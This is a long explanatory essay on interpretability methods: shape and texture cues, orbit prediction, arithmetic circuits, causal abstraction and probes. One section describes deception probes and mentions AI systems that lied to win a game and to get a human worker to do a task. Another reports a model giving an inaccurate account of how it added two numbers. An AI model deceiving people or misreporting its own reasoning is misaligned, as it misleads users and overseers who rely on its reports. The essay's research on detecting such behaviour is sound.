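Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. But shuffling small squares of a picture also creates many false edges, which might confuse a network for other reasons. They acknowledge that their methods can introduce such artefacts. They also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them very confidently, which may have favoured pictures with particular kinds of detail.

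Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both studies. They object, among other things, to reporting a preference as a ratio. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent, though the second is far better at using both. When they let networks choose from all of ImageNet's labels, average accuracy on the old mixed images was only 4 per cent for shape and 21 per cent for texture. Much of the supposed preference for texture therefore came from images whose shapes the networks could hardly recognise.

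The researchers made a new set of images, each showing only a shape or only a texture, and checked that people could recognise them. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The new test measures how well a network can use each kind of information when the other is absent, but a network that can use both might still favour one when they conflict. The image of a cat with elephant skin tests which one the network favours, though poorly.

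A standard ResNet-50 probably relies heavily on small-scale detail, and "texture" was probably too specific a name for it. What a network learns also depends on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on aerial and satellite images, it relied much more on texture, and with medical images it relied more on colour. A unit that responds to an elephant's ear in a photograph might be responding to the ear's outline, the wrinkles in its skin, or both. Someone who has already decided that the network recognises shapes, or textures, will probably label the unit accordingly without testing the alternative.

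### Predicting orbits without gravity

Even near-perfect performance on the objective may not reveal what a network has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million solar systems simulated using Newton's laws. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. That accuracy may not mean that the network learned Newton's laws.

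Vafa and colleagues doubted that accurate predictions were enough to show this. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately because he knew that they move in ellipses. But he could not explain why they do, and his ellipses were no help with other problems in physics. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

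where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Someone who knows this law can derive the ellipses and much else besides.

To tell the two kinds of knowledge apart, the researchers looked at what the network learned from further training. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends on its current state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on this state, trained the network briefly on each, and compared its answers for new orbits. If the network relied on the Newtonian state, it should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead it often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

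They then trained the network to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so the force did not depend on distance. A model that had access to the true state gave the correct law every time.

The study found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict the next move chose a legal one at least about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting a legal move doesn't require telling apart two boards that allow the same moves.

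These tests show what a network learns easily with more training, which is only indirect evidence of what it was computing before. A network could compute forces in a form that a little further training fails to use. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internals and found that it lacked even an accurate map of space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. It learned this too roughly to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

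Liu and colleagues then trained networks on exact coordinates in a simplified version of the task, adding noise to the positions so that small errors would not build up. They used probes to look inside the networks for the forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. The results depended on how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | Fit of the probe for forces (R²) | Fit of the probe for the ellipse (R²) |
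|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two kinds of network had the same objective. Networks given only two positions seem to have worked out the force and used it to find the next step. Those given 100 seem to have fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, and they predicted more accurately.

Predicting a planet's path from the force on it at each moment gives the same answer as predicting it from the planet's ellipse, as long as the planet keeps to that ellipse, so the two methods differ only in algorithm. When something disturbs the orbit, they compute different functions. If a passing star pulled on the planet, the force at each moment would still determine its path, but the old ellipse would no longer fit.

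Suppose a researcher studied the network given 100 past positions and assumed that it was calculating gravity. She would probe for the force, get an R² of about 0.9, and might well conclude that the network calculates it. Her measurement would be correct, but the network represents the ellipse much more precisely than the force. She would discover this only if she considered that the network might be fitting an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues' account also rests on probes, so it still needs to be tested by changing the network's internal activity.

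### Counting to 29

The training objective has turned out to be useful evidence about the function a language model learns. Models learn mainly by predicting the next word or word fragment, but users give them quite different tasks, such as counting letters or decoding a message. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and his colleagues predicted that models would do these tasks better when the correct answer was a common piece of text, even though its frequency should make no difference.

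The reason is easiest to see with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The probability of an answer, given the prompt, depends on how well the answer fits the prompt and on how common the answer is in general. If the prompt fully determines the answer, how common it is makes no difference. A perfect counter shown 29 letters would give every other number a probability of zero. But suppose a network's imperfect count makes 29 only three times as good a fit as 30, while 30 is ten times as common in its training text. The network should then favour 30 by 10 to 3. This is a sensible guess for a system trained to predict text, even though it is the wrong answer for someone who wanted the letters counted.

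According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30, but 17 per cent when there were 29. It decoded a message in a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

These figures come from older models and should not be taken as the error rates of current ones. OpenAI's first model optimised for reasoning, o1, did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found especially large gains on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 was still more accurate, and used fewer "thinking tokens" (the text it writes while working out an answer), when the example or task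 was probable. Its training had added a second objective without removing all the effects of the first, so it is even harder to infer a recent model's function from a single training objective.

Researchers are also trying to measure a model's built-in preferences separately from its ability to do the task. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a method based on a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Researchers give small models random strings of letters and ask how far the letters have moved. Since the strings contain no message, all 26 answers are equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model.

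A researcher who studied GPT-4 using only lists of 30 letters would see it answer correctly almost every time, and might look for the circuit that counts. Any component that raised the probability of "30" would seem to belong to that circuit, even one that merely favoured common numbers. If she used only lists of 29, she might conclude that the model could not count at all. She would need lists of both lengths to distinguish counting from a preference for common numbers, and knowing the training objective would give her a reason to try both.

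We can also test a proposed function by checking whether the system follows the rules that function requires, as with Marr's cash register. If a model's answers are probabilities, then the probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 1. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4's judgments systematically broke rules of this kind, in much the same way as people's do. A researcher who found a number inside the model that tracked these judgments could reasonably conclude that it influenced the model's answers about how likely things are, but she would be wrong to describe it as part of a system for calculating probabilities.

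### What a lie detector detects

Researchers want to detect deception in language models from the models' internal activity. He and colleagues use deception as their main example of why the computational level comes first. AI systems have already given false information to other players to win a game, and to a human worker to get a task done. Before looking for the mechanism, He and colleagues want to know what purpose the deception serves in the model's wider behaviour and what would count as success. They also ask for a formal definition of "lying" that applies to an AI system, and an account of when such a system could lie at all.

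The obvious way to build a lie detector is to train a probe on labeled examples of lies and honest answers. Whoever labels the examples has to choose among several possible definitions of a lie.

| What the model writes | Is it false? | Does it conflict with what the model represents as true? | Does it serve to mislead the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct, helpful answer | No | No | No |
| An honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
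| A false statement in a story the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No |
| A true answer that leaves out the important part in order to mislead | No | No | Yes |
| A false claim that helps it win a game | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the training examples are all like the first and last rows, the three definitions agree on every example. The probe could then score perfectly by detecting falsehood, a conflict with what the model represents as true, or an attempt to mislead. The same problem arises when the coin is always on the right. A researcher who called the result a "lying direction" might have found a direction that is also active whenever the model writes fiction, and she would find out only by testing it on the other rows.

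The last column is the hardest to define, because it seems to require that a language model can have intentions. A behavioural test might avoid some of the difficulty. Suppose a model tells a user something false, and the researcher repeats the conversation with one change, so that the user already knows the truth or has nothing to gain from it. If the falsehood served to mislead the user, it should become less common when it can no longer do so, while an honest mistake should stay about as common as before. The test is far from conclusive, since a model might also change its answer because the user has supplied the correct one. But it gives the researcher some basis for labelling examples before training a probe.

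An alarm that goes off before something bad happens could be useful even if nobody understood what triggered it, and an engineer could reasonably want one without caring whether philosophers would call the model's output a lie. But to know how often the alarm missed a lie or went off for no reason, she would still have to decide which of the model's outputs should have set it off.

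## What is lost without the algorithm

Researchers can know what a system computes, and have a good map of its parts, without knowing how it gets from input to output. This matters because two procedures that usually give the same answer can fail on different inputs.

### Finding a sound in the dark

A barn owl hunting at night has to work out where a rustle came from. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and the delay depends on the direction. Suppose the ears are a distance d apart and the sound comes from an angle θ away from straight ahead. If the source is fairly distant, the path to the far ear is longer by d sin θ. Dividing by the speed of sound, c, gives the delay:

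Δt = d sin θ / c

If the ears are 0.2 metres apart and the sound comes from 30 degrees to the right, the extra path is 0.1 metres. At 343 metres a second, sound covers it in about 0.29 milliseconds. (These ears are about as far apart as a person's. An owl's are closer together, so its delays are shorter.)

The formula is the core of a computational account because it explains why a delay indicates a direction. The sine of 150 degrees is also 0.5, so a sound from behind the listener can produce the same delay as one from in front, and the formula predicts that any method using only the delay will confuse them. But it doesn't explain how a brain could measure a delay of 0.29 milliseconds, which is shorter than a typical nerve impulse.

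In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to do it with delay lines and coincidence detectors. A delay line is a nerve fibre that a signal takes some time to travel along. A coincidence detector is a cell that fires strongly only when signals from both ears reach it together. In an example circuit, the detectors form a row. The fibre from the left ear enters at the left end, the fibre from the right ear enters at the right end, and a signal takes 0.6 milliseconds to cross the row in either direction.

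1. A sound from straight ahead reaches both ears at once. The two signals enter the row together and meet in the middle, so the middle detector fires most.
2. A sound from 30 degrees to the right reaches the right ear 0.29 milliseconds early. Its signal has crossed almost half the row before the left ear's signal enters, and the two meet about a quarter of the way along from the left end.
3. The rest of the brain can now tell the direction from which detector is most active, without timing anything.

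Experiments on barn owls largely confirmed this model. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recording and staining cells would have produced such a good explanation if nobody had known what to look for. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit, so a researcher who assumed that every animal works like an owl would have looked for the wrong thing in gerbils.

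According to one proposal, the mammalian brain compares two large groups of cells, one on each side. Each group responds more strongly the further the sound is towards the opposite side, and the balance between the groups gives the direction. Damage should affect this method differently from Jeffress's. An owl that lost a few neighbouring detectors should have trouble with sounds from one direction, while an animal that compares two groups and lost the same number of cells from one of them should misjudge almost every direction slightly. The formula for the delay applies to both animals, so we can't use it to predict which result to expect.

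### Several kinds of learning that look like one

In motor adaptation experiments, people learn to correct for a disturbance to their movements. For example, a person might steer a cursor towards a target with a hand they can't see, while a computer rotates the cursor's path by 30 degrees. The first attempt misses by 30 degrees, and the misses gradually shrink.

A simple rule can produce this pattern. If the person corrects a fifth of the remaining error after each attempt, the misses will be 30 degrees, then 24, then about 19, and so on. Many researchers have linked this kind of error-based learning to the cerebellum, partly because of Marr's early theory. They have made considerable progress in explaining how its circuits might do it.

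Krakauer and colleagues report that careful behavioural experiments have found several distinct learning algorithms whose combined effect can look just like error-based learning in the cerebellum. For instance, a person might deliberately aim to one side of the target while the brain also recalibrates the movement automatically.

Researchers can separate automatic recalibration from deliberate aiming by turning off the rotation and asking the person to aim straight at the target. If recalibration produced the whole correction, the hand should miss by 30 degrees in the opposite direction. If 18 of the 30 degrees came from deliberate aiming, it should miss by only 12. A researcher who saw only the original learning curve might search the cerebellum for the source of all 30 degrees, and be puzzled when damage there left some of the learning intact.

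### Adding on a clock face

The same problem arises in small artificial networks, where researchers can write out the alternative procedures exactly. In modular addition, numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. Hours on a clock have a modulus of 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add with a modulus of 59 and described two ways of doing it.

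Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. On an ordinary clock face, w is 30 degrees. A network may use a larger angle and go around the circle several times before it has placed every number.

The "clock" procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points, using the standard rules for combining rotations:

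cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

The "pizza" procedure averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket points at half the angle the network needs. The number in front of it can be negative, in which case the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, hence the name. The score for an answer c is now

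|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

On an ordinary clock face, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150. To compute 3 + 5, the clock procedure adds these angles to get 240 degrees, the position of 8. The pizza procedure also gets 240, by doubling the angle of the midpoint between the two points, which is 120 degrees. But the midpoint is only 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge, so the pizza procedure gives 8 a score of 0.87 rather than 1.

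The further apart the two numbers are on the circle, the closer their midpoint is to the centre. All the sums below equal 8.

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The pizza procedure therefore scores every answer zero and cannot choose between them, while the clock procedure still favours the correct answer as strongly as it does for other pairs.

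Zhong and colleagues' pizza network still got every sum right because it used several circles with different steps. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left this network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while a clock network with three circles still got everything right. The undamaged networks gave the same answers, so predicting how damage would affect a network requires knowing which procedure it used.

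Which procedure a network learned depended on its design. The clock has to multiply one input by another, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input. The pizza needs only absolute values, which a network can easily build from its simplest units. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with strong attention usually learned the clock, and those with weak attention the pizza. Some networks learned other procedures, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

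### Whether these are two algorithms or one

Researchers have since disputed whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several possibilities, but only 10 fits both.

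McCracken and colleagues think a network's units provide looser clues of the same kind. Each unit responds to a range of similar answers, units tuned to different steps round the circle respond to different ranges, and the right answer is the one that fits them all. The number of different steps a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They think the clock and the pizza differ in much the same way as two programs that use the same search procedure with different data structures.

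Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock does not arise in practice. They examined the signals reaching the first layer of units after attention in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published. If the clock network had already added the angles, these signals should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as they would if the network had averaged the two points. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

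*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports evidence that seems to point the other way. It describes networks trained to add modulo 31 under several learning rules. In the pizza procedure, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used a measure of this dependence that is near 1 when the distance hardly matters. Their clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. The newer networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so by this measure they are more clock-like than the original clock network.

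In the same work, the clock formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in scores generated directly from the pizza formula. A researcher who used only the easier test of how well the clock formula fits could therefore mistake the pizza algorithm for the clock algorithm.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely mainly on an early stage of the computation, while *Grokking Can Be Steered* relies mainly on the final scores. A network could start without adding the angles and still produce final scores that do not depend on the distance between the numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found something close to this in a third kind of network, which received the two numbers side by side.

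Whether the two procedures count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes, as Sun and Toneva found when they tried to define equivalent explanations. Someone who wants to know which sums are fragile needs to know whether the score depends on the distance between the numbers. Calling both procedures versions of the same theorem would leave that out.

### How language models add

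Language models learn to add without being programmed to, and researchers have described their method in several ways. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules of thumb. When a model computes 226 − 68, one unit might raise the probability of every answer between 150 and 180, while others respond to whether a number is even or what digit it ends in. No single unit determines the answer, but together they make 158 the most probable answer.

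To test this, the researchers silenced all the units that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and usually fell less on other problems. More rules applied to the problems the main model got wrong than to those it got right, though the researchers had expected the models to make mistakes when too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

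In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models, two of which Nikankin's team had also studied. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 shows the last digit, so 36 and 86 share a position on it, and the one that repeats every 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. In one model, GPT-J, middle layers combined the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, and later layers turned this into an answer.

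When the researchers replaced the model's activity for one of the numbers with values calculated from these circles and the line, the model recovered the right answer nearly as well as with the original activity. This is good evidence about how the models represent numbers, but the evidence about the steps is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models use the clock procedure, but they could not find the multiplication it requires, and they accept that it may be only one of several methods.

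The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that responds when the answer ends in 8 implements a rule of thumb, but it also detects a position on the circle that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues consider circles like these only part of the explanation, because the models use many other rules. The disagreement matters most for sums nobody has tested. A single procedure should work wherever the model represents both numbers properly, but a collection of rules could have gaps almost anywhere.

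In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer while another works out the last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the carrying method taught in schools.

The two methods should go wrong in different ways. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and makes this mistake only on sums that need a carry. A poor estimate could give 85 or 105, even on 31 + 64, which needs no carry. A user who believed the model's description would check only the sums that need a carry, and could miss errors in the others.

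Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 units for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Language models represent the months in a circle, so someone who knew only the representation would expect the model to move round the circle instead.

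The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. When they copied it from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14. If the model had only been moving round a circle of 12 months, 14 and 2 would have been the same position.

This procedure helps to explain the model's mistakes. When the number of months to add was no more than 12, the model got 82 per cent of the questions right, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. A model that adds first has to convert a sum above 12 back into a month, whereas for a model that moved round a circle, going from December to January would be no harder than any other step. Even when the model gave the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of their tests. Asked for the month twenty months after October,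 for example, the model correctly reached 30 but failed to convert it to June. Someone trying to fix these errors would do better to work on the conversion than on the addition.

All these models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may add differently. Even models of a similar age must differ in some ways, because some process a number like 47 as a single unit of text and others split it into digits.

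### A switch that can be made of anything

An algorithm can also explain why systems with different parts behave alike. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that engineers cannot predict what a machine will do from a list of its parts, because the same parts do different things when arranged differently. Different parts can also do the same thing. The switch described earlier, for example, can be made from any two components that inhibit each other in the right way.

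Suppose an outside signal excites component X, which switches on when its total input is above 2. Component Y is on whenever X is off, and while Y is on, it subtracts 4 from X's input.

At first X is off and Y is on, so the signal has to rise above 6 to switch X on. Once on, X switches Y off, which stops Y from reducing X's input, so X stays on until the signal falls to 2. When the signal is 4, X may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier. The pair therefore has a memory that neither component has alone. Cells use this arrangement to make reversible processes happen in a fixed order, because a small drop in the signal does not undo a step.

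Bechtel and Shagrir find a similar principle in the brain. In one common pattern, a well-connected region exchanges signals with two others. Models show that this can keep activity in distant regions synchronized, despite the time signals take to travel between them.

A wiring pattern alone does not seem to be an algorithm in Marr's sense, because it doesn't specify what the signals represent. The switch becomes part of an algorithm only when we add, for example, that X being on represents that some event has happened. Bechtel and Shagrir reply to this objection that biologists increasingly describe such circuits as carrying information. Still, the pattern explains why this arrangement works and many others would not, which neither the task nor a list of the parts explains.

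### Models that stop at the ideal answer

Some psychologists have tried to explain the mind without saying much about algorithms. Their Bayesian models calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from given starting beliefs and evidence. If people's answers are close to the ideal, the model explains why those answers make sense. In 2006 three supporters of this approach wrote that it makes "no commitment" about how the mind solves the problem.

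In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that Bayesian models that ignore evidence about mental processes have too few constraints. If modellers don't measure the environment either, they can choose whatever starting assumptions make the ideal answer match what people do. Nick Chater and other Bayesians replied that their models often do make explicit assumptions about the environment. They also defended starting with the function, as Marr had recommended. They argued that we would be much more likely to work out the algorithm of a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols if we first realised that it adds.

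Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how we would discover that a calculator adds. They think we would need clues from the environment, and that Bayesian methods might help where those clues are hard to see. The calculator example is also a partial concession to Jones and Love, because it treats the algorithm as worth finding. Chater's side makes a good case for studying the function first, but that case doesn't justify stopping there.

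A model of the ideal answer doesn't predict how a person will get it wrong. Suppose someone sees three prices, 2, 4 and 12, and has to estimate their average. The right answer is 6, whatever order they come in. But a person who can't remember all three might keep a single running estimate and move it halfway towards each new price. In the order given, the estimate goes from 2 to 3 to 7.5. In the reverse order, it goes from 12 to 8 to 5. We can tell that both answers are wrong by comparing them with the ideal answer, but we need to know the procedure to predict that the first will be too high and the second too low.

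Many researchers now use both. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends comparing a system with the ideal and treating the differences as clues to its algorithm. Its example is models that handle both images and text. These models are very accurate at finding an object that differs from the rest in a single feature, such as colour. When the target differs only in its combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, they do worse as the number of objects grows. They also sometimes report combinations that are not there, much as a person who glances at a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. Both kinds of error would be expected from a system that processes many objects at once and mixes up the features they share, but the task itself gives no reason to expect them.

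An algorithm can also predict how quickly people answer. In a classic experiment, people were faster to confirm that a canary can sing than that a canary can fly. Both statements are true, so a list of true statements would not explain the difference. Psychologists proposed that people store "can sing" with canaries but "can fly" with birds, so confirming that a canary can fly takes an extra step.

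For engineers, the most useful predictions may be about inputs nobody has tried. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B gives us reason to trust it on sums it has not seen, provided it keeps using that mechanism. A high test score doesn't justify the same trust, because a collection of narrow rules might score just as well. Knowing the mechanism also helps engineers see where to stop trusting the model. Llama-3.1-8B reads any number up to 999 as a single unit of text but splits longer ones into pieces, so it needs another procedure to carry from one piece to the next.

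## What is lost without the implementation

An algorithm that would explain a system's behaviour is only a candidate until someone shows that the system's parts carry it out. Researchers who treat the parts as a detail to fill in later can't tell which of several algorithms the system runs, and they will struggle to explain what damage does to it or to change it on purpose.

### Swapping a partial sum

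To test whether a neural network follows a particular algorithm, researchers often use causal abstraction, the method of matching interventions that Méloux and colleagues applied to their XOR network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might work out a + b first, then add c. To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher would take these steps.

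1. Write the algorithm as a small model with one intermediate value, s = a + b, and an output, s + c.
2. Choose a place in the network whose activity might stand for s.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at that place.
4. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activity at that place with the recorded activity.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's. In the algorithm, the swap changes s from 3 to 9, so the answer should change from 6 to 12.

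If the two agree for every pair of inputs, the activity at that place plays the role of s. One pair is not enough, and this pair is a poor choice because each number in the second input is 3 more than its counterpart in the first. A network that added b and c first would therefore also answer 12, which is 1 + 5 + 6. Recording the activity from (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish these possibilities.

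| What the swapped activity stands for | Answer to (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 10 |
| c | 12 |
| a + b | 13 |
| a + c | 15 |
| b + c | 16 |
| The whole total | 19 |

Even an answer of 13 doesn't show that the network has added *a* and *b*, because the swapped activity might contain the two numbers separately. The researcher can check this by trying to swap *a* alone. If she finds activity that changes the answer to 9, the network still holds *a* separately at that stage.

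Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran tests like these on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They first trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4 they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11 they could swap only the total. Between these layers, no partial sum fitted all the inputs, but the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of either other pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second.

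Pîslar and her co-authors concluded that the network holds different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several simple algorithms, assigning each input to the one that fit it and leaving some inputs unassigned. The closer the fit they demanded, the fewer inputs they could explain. The obvious guess that the network adds from left to right is only partly true. No one could have learned this from the network's answers, because they were all correct.

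### Mappings that fit any algorithm

In the example, the partial sum had its own location. Trained networks usually spread a piece of information over many units, and each unit helps carry several pieces. Suppose two units have activities p and q, and the network represents the partial sum as p + q and another quantity as p − q.

| | p | q | p + q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
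| Input (4, 6, 9) | 3 | 7 | 10 | −4 |
| After swapping the sum into the first input | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 1 |

Copying p or q alone would give the wrong sum, and copying both would disturb the other information. The researcher has to translate the activities into p + q and p − q, swap the first, and translate back. Researchers usually train this translation, called a mapping, by adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

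Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which combine activities in fixed proportions, as p + q does. Some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways, so this restriction could make researchers miss an algorithm that a network uses. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restriction, any algorithm fits any network perfectly, so the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses.

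The proof assumes that the network solves the task and has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that each layer responds differently to every input and can produce every output. Under these conditions, a flexible mapping can, in effect, recover the whole input from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activity to produce that answer, so the mapping itself carries out the algorithm regardless of how the network solves the task.

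Sutter and his co-authors also trained such mappings, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm they tested finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. In untrained Pythia models with random weights, flexible mappings agreed with the algorithm almost perfectly. The largest model they used began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible mapping fitted it nearly perfectly from the start. A linear mapping came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training.

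Testing the mapping on new material is a partial remedy. The mappings failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. When there is no such reason, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) replied that the theorem is less of a problem than it seems. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which a mapping exists, because the mapping shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every such algorithm explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

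Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If she uses a general procedure, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A contrived mapping gives no grounds for that prediction, because nothing ensures that the arrows will produce the right activity. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the prediction is reliable only if the algorithm uses the system's own encoding. If they are right, judging a claim about a network's algorithm requires knowing something about how its units store information.

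According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each quantity. The paper instead uses a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which each quantity in the algorithm has its own group of variables in the network.

Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are", which no competent language model should follow. They trained a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and swapping the supposed gender feature changed which verb the model preferred. The model's activity differs between men and women along one direction, and an unrelated direction affects the verb. The mapping had combined the two, so a difference in gender pushed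 the activity towards a different verb.

A plausible rule can also seem to match a network's activity even when the network doesn't depend on it. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, and researchers looked for the carried 1 in its activity. For 27 + 64, removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a mapping that produced such changes, but when they deleted the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They could also use the same signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a carried 1 would never do.

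Someone who relied on the swaps alone would have concluded that the model carries the 1 the way children learn to at school. The deletion is good evidence against this, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### What removing a part shows

Finding information in a system does not show that the system uses it. *Parasite Features* illustrates this with an imaginary language model that has one extra unit. The unit's activity is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender from this unit perfectly, but deleting the unit would not change the model's output.

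Real systems also contain information that seems to go unused. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could tell what category of object a person was seeing from activity across much of the visual system. Only some of that activity predicted how the person categorised the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

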